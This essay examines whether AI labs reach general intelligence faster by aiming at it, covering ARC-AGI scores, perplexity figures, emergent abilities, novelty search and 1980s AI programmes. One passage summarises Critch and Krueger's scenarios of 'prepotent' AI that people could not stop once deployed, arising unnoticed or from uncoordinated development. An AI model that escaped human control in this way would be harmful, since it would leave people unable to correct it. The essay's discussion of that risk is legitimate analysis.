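Early aviators could make progress without a perfect definition of flight, because they could measure parts of the problem. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested small model wings in a wind tunnel and used the results to design a better glider. A vague goal can direct work in the same way, as long as researchers have something useful to measure.

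### ARC-AGI-3 and aiming by benchmark

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, are an attempt to provide such a measure. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The first benchmark used grid puzzles in which the solver had to work out a rule from a few examples. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private test. In 2024, 1,430 teams entered and the best score was 53.5%, achieved with a technique that continues training a model while it attempts the test.

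*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) credits the 2024 contest with encouraging researchers to explore new approaches and publish their code. The organisers are judging their own contest, but a measurable target does seem to have directed research before anyone had agreed what AGI was.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small game-like environments. The machine must discover the rules and the objective without instructions. For each level, the score is roughly the number of actions a typical successful person took, divided by the number the machine took, then squared. If the person took 10 actions and the machine took 100, the machine scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more.

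When the foundation says that humans can solve every environment, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it, not that an average person could complete them all. Even a test built for comparison with people depends on a choice about which people set the human level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives later scores of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores come from much the same minimal harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and what it retains between moves.

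Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. In one such run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Chollet has accepted such features as fair if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model therefore has two defensible scores that differ by 37 points.

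ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had already said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its stated reason is that the benchmark's environments are small and predictable, with fixed goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. OpenAI, by contrast, declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% result, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

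ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target". Chollet, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a benchmark that is easy for humans and impossible for AI. A laboratory could not design for that in advance and could only keep passing tests until people ran out of new ones.

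Aiming at a benchmark can also make it less informative. If an aircraft carries ten tonnes, the fact that engineers designed it to do so is no reason to doubt the result. But ARC Prize regards general intelligence as the ability to handle problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for, so the more a laboratory prepares for the test, the less a high score is evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize therefore keeps most of the environments private and tries to discount scores that come from special preparation.

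Some evidence supports that precaution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers at Duke University built a harness using a few of the public environments. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0% on another. On the previous benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC number codes for colours although nobody had given it the codes. The foundation took this as a strong sign that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

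The gains of 2026 are harder to interpret. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less, and it scored lower than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, though they don't show what data Anthropic used.

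A model can move closer to one definition of human-level intelligence without moving closer to another. TNW reports that when Astra came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it better than its predecessor at long-horizon knowledge work but worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. A single benchmark is weak evidence of how useful a model is at work. Still, a laboratory following ARC Prize's definition would have seen the release as a major success, while one following a definition closer to the one in OpenAI's charter might have seen it as a setback.

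So the first premise is only partly true. A laboratory can choose a definition, measure its progress and decide what to work on next, but no agreed result would show that it had reached human-level intelligence. The lack of an agreed stopping point does not make the goal safer, because a developer trying to raise a score could build a system that exceeds human level in many dangerous abilities while people were still arguing about whether human-level intelligence had arrived.

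## General ability as a by-product of narrower work

A laboratory can produce a fairly general system without choosing any of those definitions. Every large language model begins with pretraining, which only trains the model to predict text and includes no description of intelligence, reasoning or useful work.

### From guessing text to doing tasks

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next would have had a slightly higher probability. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

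A language model learning to predict text can reduce its error most easily by learning which words are common and which tend to follow which. After that, it can improve only by capturing whatever else the text depends on. It needs a fact to complete "The capital of Mongolia is". The internet contains too many different sums for a model to memorise them all, so a method of adding helps it predict what follows "3,718 + 4,256 =". Keeping track of what earlier lines did helps it predict computer code. Nobody has to set out to teach the model geography, arithmetic or programming, because learning each of them lowers its error.

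In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which a model must recite arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. In remarks reproduced by the programmer Willison, he said that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He thought this was why developers found it hard to train models that memorise less.

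A model that only memorised its training data would be little use on new problems. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a small model trained on the board game Othello had learned more than that. They trained it to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its predictions were almost always legal moves. They could also read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to match. The model had formed something like a board because tracking the board helps to predict moves. Othello is a small game with exact rules, so a language model's representation of the world may be much less complete.

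Text also contains many tasks together with their solutions, such as articles with summaries and questions with answers. A person can therefore get a model to do a task by writing the start of a document in which the solution would come next.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, a 2017 paper by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI, reported an early by-product of this kind. The researchers trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its units learned to track whether a review was favourable. A simple classifier built on the model's internal features scored 91.8% at judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, compared with a previous best of 90.2%.

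GPT-2 came two years later and could attempt several tasks without being shown any examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) got it to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, as people do online. It could also translate a little French into English, even though they had tried to remove pages in other languages from its training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text. It did both badly. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article on the usual measure of overlap with human summaries.

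GPT-3, released in 2020, did much better when the prompt included a few examples. The examples didn't change its parameters, so it was picking up the task from the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues reported that the largest version correctly answered every two-digit addition problem, about 80% of the three-digit ones, and only about 10% of the five-digit ones. When they searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems, they found only 17, so the model could not have memorised most of the answers.

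### Cross-entropy, perplexity and OpenAI's figures

The quantity that pretraining reduces is cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to N

Here xᵢ is the token in position i, p is the probability the model assigned to it based on the preceding tokens, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. The reciprocal of perplexity, e^(−L), is roughly the probability the model typically gives to the right token.

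Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate perplexity. Suppose a model starts from "I" and gives the three remaining words probabilities of 10%, 50% and 20%. The average of the negative logarithms is about 1.54, so the perplexity is about 4.6 and the typical probability is about 22%.

OpenAI published figures of this kind for its own models on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. Training a predictor is equivalent, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. The last row below gives the range in which he expects further abilities.

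| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability he associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

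The perplexities and probabilities assume that the log-perplexities use natural logarithms, as in Raschka's account of OpenAI's chart. A rise from 37% to 47% could be enough to separate a chatbot from a machine that does original mathematics, because the gains multiply from one token to the next. Over a typical stretch of ten tokens, the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives the right text about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 would. Used as a compressor, it would need about 1.10 bits per token, compared with 1.43 for GPT-3.5.

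It was hard to predict from the loss what the models would do. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki stressed that it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either, and said that OpenAI may not be testing for it. The typical probability passes 50% in that range, but the formula doesn't connect this with any particular ability.

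His main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving open problems to its models for more than a year, and after an upgrade to the model at about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a Slack thread. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, believes this account but does not think it shows that the lower loss caused the jump. Many things about the models were improving at once, probably including the later training that teaches them to reason. The perplexity of the base model (the model after pretraining) does not reflect that training.

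Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in perplexity as a metric, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It misses progress made outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Finally, some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, progress on the metric would appear to slow even as each small gain brought a larger increase in ability.

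Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, add to the first problem. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder guesses, so its average loss rises even if the model is no worse. thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead, which would avoid this problem. A low score also doesn't guarantee truth, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can predict text full of common mistakes very well by making the same mistakes.

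*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses data that OpenAI provided to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 base models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small. thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but allows that it could be.

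### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) suggests that general ability often arrives abruptly, which could leave a developer who wasn't aiming for it little time to notice. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

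Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is marked correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will produce the whole answer about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token, that rises to about 3%, and at 90% to about 35%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though accuracy per token improves steadily.

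"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it got wrong, and the improvement became much smoother. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or close to it. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh scoring method.

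Harsh scoring explains many of the jumps on graphs, but it is sometimes appropriate. A program with one wrong token may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. Someone who depends on the result sees a sudden change, even if a researcher with a finer measure could have predicted it. Pachocki's mathematical example can be read the same way. Settling an open problem is all-or-nothing, so the flood of solutions doesn't show whether the models' partial attempts had been improving steadily.

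Later work gave some support to each side. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, including school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. This was also true under smoother scoring, so scoring does not seem to explain every jump. The thresholds depend on the study's own data and tokenizer, so they cannot be applied to OpenAI's figures.

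Forecasting has also worked for some abilities and not for others. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting the model's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, and it already knew how to measure both results. The report's counterexample is a test of whether a model can judge a decision without being swayed by how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

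The dispute has therefore narrowed. Developers can often forecast an ability that they have thought of and can detect faintly in smaller models. They have no trend to extrapolate for an ability that nobody has thought to measure, and they are most likely to overlook an ability in this way when it arises as a by-product of narrower work.

### One objective, two kinds of organisation

OpenAI says it intends to build AGI, but its models' general ability also starts out as a by-product. Training reduces errors in predicting text, and the models gain skills in mathematics and hacking as their predictions improve. Anthropic trains its models in a similar way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

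In the most direct comparison, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, which Suleyman described as roughly similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to thezvi. Suleyman also described his field's purpose as building safe AGI, so Microsoft isn't an example of a company without that goal, although such a company could have produced the same result.

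*BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that Bloomberg, which sells financial information, built for financial tasks such as judging the tone of company news. Bloomberg trained it on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model did well on financial tasks and was competitive with models of similar size on general ones. It was far from human-level, but Bloomberg had an ordinary commercial reason to train a general model.

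The breadth of the data matters as much as the objective. The Othello model also learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, but more training on Othello would not have taught it French. Narrow work therefore leads to general ability only when it gives someone a reason to train on varied data. Work with language often does, because ordinary jobs such as answering customers or searching documents draw on facts and skills from almost any subject.

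A stated goal can still affect choices other than the training objective, such as how large a model a company builds, how long it keeps going after its products are good enough, and what it puts in the data. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. OpenAI's use of its own code as the main test set may also be a sign of its aims, since a company that hopes to automate AI research has good reason to want models that predict such code well. The code may equally have been a convenient source of text that the models had not already seen.

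### Training that does aim at abilities

Ability gained through reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, is harder to describe as a by-product. The model attempts a task, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs that must pass tests. Developers choose the tasks, so they choose, at least roughly, what the model gets better at.

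thezvi points out that GPT-5.2's base model was little better at prediction than GPT-4's, although it came almost three years later. On that reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, and better prediction explains little of it. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. Pretraining contributed heavily again only with the models of 2026.

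Pachocki would say that the later methods mainly draw out what the model learned in pretraining. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but given many attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. The training had made good solutions more frequent without adding many new ones. By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that, after longer training on more varied tasks, their model could solve some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. Both teams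 used models much smaller than today's frontier ones, and developers now do far more reinforcement learning, so neither result settles how much of a current model's ability this training creates.

Reinforcement learning also has by-products. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding little more than correct answers and a required format. During training, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Without being told to, it also began to write longer solutions and to go back and check its earlier steps, a habit that is useful well beyond mathematics contests.

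Reinforcement learning weakens, but doesn't overturn, the claim that organisations use the same algorithms to the same end whether or not they aim at general intelligence. A company that sells programming tools would train its models on programming tasks even if it didn't want AGI, because customers pay for working programs. Its training would differ only if a declared goal of AGI led it to train for abilities that no customer had asked for. Organisations that aim at general intelligence and those that arrive at it by accident therefore differ mostly in what they intend, expect and look for, and their training procedures can be nearly identical.

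### The dangers of arriving without aiming

Nobody tests a model for everything, so it matters what an organisation looks for. A team that builds a coding assistant will test whether the assistant's programs run, but it has less reason to test whether the assistant can also break into other people's computers or persuade strangers to give away their passwords.

Outsiders have discovered important abilities in models that were already on sale. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to problems they gave to one of OpenAI's models, and its score on one arithmetic test rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model already had the ability before they added the instruction. In this case the ability was harmless, and the company that had missed it was deliberately trying to build AGI.

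Developers that declare the goal can therefore still be surprised by what their models can do, as Pachocki's admission about untested abilities also shows, though less so than developers that reach general ability as a by-product. OpenAI at least expects its next model to do something new and can assign people to find out what. A company that thinks of its model as a better search engine may not expect new abilities or have budgeted to look for them.

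That disadvantage is smaller for a company behind the frontier. If other developers have reported that models at a certain loss can find security flaws, a company approaching that loss has been warned. The warning is most useful if the company can measure its own model on the same scale. Microsoft could do so because OpenAI gave it the evaluation data, which Suleyman called a special case. Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity would face the same difficulty of measuring different companies' models on one scale.

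Responsibility is also harder to assign when general ability is a by-product. If an organisation says it is building AGI, others can fairly easily ask who is in charge of making it safe. If general ability instead accumulates over ten releases of a translation service, managers will judge each release by the quality of its translations, and no single release may seem a large enough change to justify stopping. Rules can assign responsibility without relying on declared aims. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Such a rule covers a large model built for narrow reasons, though it may miss a smaller one that later methods have made just as capable.

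The danger is harder to attribute to any one developer when no single developer has built the whole system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) analysed "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was deployed. Such AI need not be human-level in every respect, and developers could build it without meaning to. In one scenario, unrecognised prepotence, developers don't realise how powerful their system is or could become. In another, uncoordinated development, several groups each contribute something and the combination is dangerous, even though none of them planned it.

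The industry already divides the work in a way that fits the second scenario. One company can release a pretrained model, another can train it further to use tools, and a third can build a harness that lets it run for days and gives it access to a bank account. Raschka distinguishes these same stages. Each company may test its own contribution carefully and never see the finished system. The harness can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

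Critch and Krueger were describing possibilities, and they wrote before anybody had assembled language models into agents on a large scale. Their scenarios show that abandoning the goal would leave some routes to danger open, because the companies in such a chain could all be selling ordinary products. The scenarios do not show how likely an uncoordinated disaster is. A laboratory that declares the goal can be surprised by its own model, but it usually controls more of the chain and has at least told people what it is trying to make.

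## Whether stating the goal makes success likelier or sooner

Narrow work can produce fairly general systems, but the second premise, that a laboratory will reach general intelligence sooner by aiming at it, might still be true. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two computer scientists who later worked at OpenAI, are doubtful about ambitious goals of any kind. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards a distant goal seldom resemble it, so people who judge each step by how closely it resembles the goal will reject the ones they need. One of their examples is the vacuum tube. Someone funding work on computing in 1900 would probably have paid for better gears, but vacuum tubes, which engineers developed for other purposes, later made the first electronic computers possible.

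### The maze experiment

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using the robot's distance from nearby walls and a rough compass bearing to a target. An evolutionary algorithm tried many such networks, scored them, copied the high scorers with small random changes, and repeated.

They compared two ways of scoring. In one, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the target. In the other, it scored higher if its robot finished somewhere new. The novelty of a finishing point x was its average distance from the nearest finishing points of other robots:

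ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i from 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest finishing point among those of the current robots and an archive of earlier ones, and k was 15. The target's position did not affect this score. As a check, they also ran the algorithm with random scores.

The mazes had dead ends close to the target. A robot scored on closeness could do well by driving into one and staying there. In the hard maze, the only route to the target first led much further away from it. Lehman and Stanley call a measure deceptive when it rewards moves in the wrong direction like this.

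| Maze | Runs solved, scoring closeness | Runs solved, scoring novelty | Runs solved, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, the search for novelty needed an average of 18,274 trials, about a third of the 56,334 needed by the search for the goal. Simulated two-legged robots evolved for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, while those evolved to cover distance walked 2.88 metres.

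Later experiments showed much the same weakness in scoring candidates by their closeness to the goal. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), this method solved the medium maze in all 50 runs but never solved two harder ones. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it failed in all 100 runs on the most deceptive maze. Rewarding novelty did not guarantee success either. It solved the hardest maze in the 2022 paper in only 14 of 50 runs.

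*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the maze as a metaphor for search, but it is an imperfect one for a research laboratory. The algorithm favours whichever network finishes nearest the target, whereas a research director who wants AGI can knowingly fund work that looks nothing like it. The closeness score is more like a benchmark than a stated goal. The maze experiment is therefore a good argument against choosing projects by how close they seem to AGI, but a weaker one against wanting AGI at all.

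Lehman and Stanley also kept the target in mind themselves. They checked whether each robot had reached it, and they measured novelty by finishing point because the task was to reach a particular place. When they removed two outer walls, robots could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering across empty ground, and the method nearly always failed. Research has few limits like those walls, so curiosity alone could produce endless variety without producing an intelligent machine.

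Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that searching for novelty is simply better. They suggested using it to find a rough solution, then refining that solution with an objective. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they claimed more broadly that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved".

Some evidence also comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, describes how Stanley and Brian Woolley gave an algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets, and it could not evolve them again to the same standard. The visitors had produced the images without a target, though their tastes guided their choices.

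### Three programmes that raised the money

In the early 1980s, two governments and an American research consortium began funding machine intelligence on a large scale. In the table, the cost of Strategic Computing is from Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), and the figures for Cyc are from Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

| Programme | Years | Cost | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
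| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1994 | About ¥57 billion (about $320 million) | Parallel computers that reason over large stores of knowledge | Five working machines, but no commercial success |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | Machine vision, speech, language and expert reasoning for military use | Useful parts, but no intelligent machine |
| Cyc, United States | From 1984 | $200 million and 2,000 person-years | General intelligence from hand-written common sense | About 30 million statements and some business uses |

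The Fifth Generation project aimed at only part of human intelligence. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers questions by proving statements from them. They hoped to build machines that could make 100 million to a billion inferences a second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. They built parallel machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that they soon outperformed the project's.

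Strategic Computing is harder to classify, because DARPA wanted several human abilities but its plan did not call for one machine that could do nearly everything a person can. In the plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA promised computers with "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning". Roland and Shiman describe the intended machines as able to see, hear, speak and think like a human. But the plan's formal goal was a broad range of technology, demonstrated in a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

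The programme's founders disagreed about how far a goal should direct research. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to build general technology and follow the results wherever they led. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on specific military products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper also knew research was uncertain but thought DARPA needed to promise such products to get a larger computing budget.

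He got the budget, but the parts never came together as a whole. Roland and Shiman report that expert systems and vision, the two most promising technologies, were the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the plan's targets. DARPA later added a logistics program called DART, whose help in the 1991 Gulf War, by some accounts, justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* argues that calling the whole undertaking a failure would be misleading.

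That seems a fair judgement of the spending, but DARPA still didn't get its intelligent machine. Roland and Shiman conclude that research at such an early stage should aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. One small project from the period looks more important now than it did then. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to steer NavLab, the university's experimental van. His method was closer to today's AI than the expert systems DARPA had placed so much hope in.

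Of the three projects, Cyc most clearly aimed at general intelligence. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984, believing that a machine needed an enormous amount of common sense before it could learn by reading. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his team typed in: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. By then, the team had spent a person-century on the work and entered about a million such statements, according to *CYC*.

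Lenat expected Cyc eventually to take over its own learning and even conduct scientific experiments, but that never happened. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its use by banks and financial firms. In one case, it spotted possible insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other because they had once sat next to each other. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years and says the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse. But Wolfram's *Logic, Math and AI* calls Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone.

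The goal helped raise money in each case, but it was no guide to which method would work. Lenat's commitment to the goal may even have kept him on the wrong method for longer, since he could always hope that the next million statements would be enough. A company that only wanted a better search engine would probably have dropped the method sooner.

### From translation to GPT-3

The method that did scale came from researchers working on translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer. For each word in a sentence, a transformer calculates how much weight to give the others and combines information from them accordingly. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the words at once during training. Graphics processors, which chip companies originally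 developed for video games, are well suited to this because they do thousands of calculations in parallel.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their best model in three and a half days on eight of these processors. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the previous best. They hoped to try the design on images, audio and video, but didn't mention general intelligence.

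OpenAI was already training language models, including the one that learned to track the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and it adopted the transformer quickly. Its researcher Alec Radford told Levy, in Wired's *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), that he then made more progress in two weeks than he had in two years. Other companies were also building larger transformers.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
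|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million |
| BERT-large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion |

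OpenAI was the only one of these four companies that had declared AGI as its mission, and it did not always lead in model size. Within a year of GPT-2, the other three had built larger models. GPT-3 was then ten times the size of Microsoft's model. Google's GShard, built to translate 100 languages into English, was larger still, but it used only a small fraction of its parameters on each word and so needed much less computing than its size suggests.

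Researchers at a search company had also noticed early on that scale paid off. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu showed that errors fell predictably as training data grew, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. OpenAI's version came three years later, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For a model with N parameters and enough data, they found

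L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. That is a small gain for a large expense, but the curve showed no sign of flattening over the range they tested. Anyone who thought that lower loss would eventually bring general intelligence had a reason to keep paying.

### Why anyone paid for it

Cheaper computing cannot explain this growth on its own; somebody also had to decide to spend more. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, estimated that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost of a given training run takes about eight years to fall tenfold. But the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier,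 Rahman and colleagues, 2024).

At OpenAI, the goal seems to have determined how much money the founders thought they needed. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the company recounts that in early 2017 they began calculating how much computing AGI might require, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk, a co-founder, told them in a 2018 email that even several hundred million would not be enough. OpenAI published this account during a legal dispute with Musk, so it had reason to choose emails that helped its case. But the emails were written at the time, and estimating the profits from a more modest product, such as a slightly better translator, would not have led anyone to such large sums.

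A month before Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in training large models. Microsoft had needed about six months just to train its own copy of BERT-large, he wrote in the email, which became public during the American government's antitrust case against Google. He was impressed by the scale of ambition at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Google Brain did not have AGI as its declared purpose, so a laboratory could evidently be ambitious enough to worry Microsoft without stating that goal.

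Belief in AGI explains why OpenAI asked for so much money, and commercial rivalry largely explains why Microsoft provided it. It is harder to say how long the same models would have taken to build without that belief. Excluding GShard, Google's largest model in the table grew about 32-fold in the year from BERT-large to T5. At that pace, Google would have passed GPT-3's size by about August 2020. Instead, it announced LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, in May 2021, and did not release it to the public at first.

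Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Google had seen GPT-3 by then. But Google had the money, the chips and the transformer, and still did not hurry. A search company has good reason to prefer a small model because it has to run the model on an enormous number of queries. The goal therefore probably mattered most between about 2018 and late 2022, when ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use a large model. After that, a company could justify the expense without believing in AGI.

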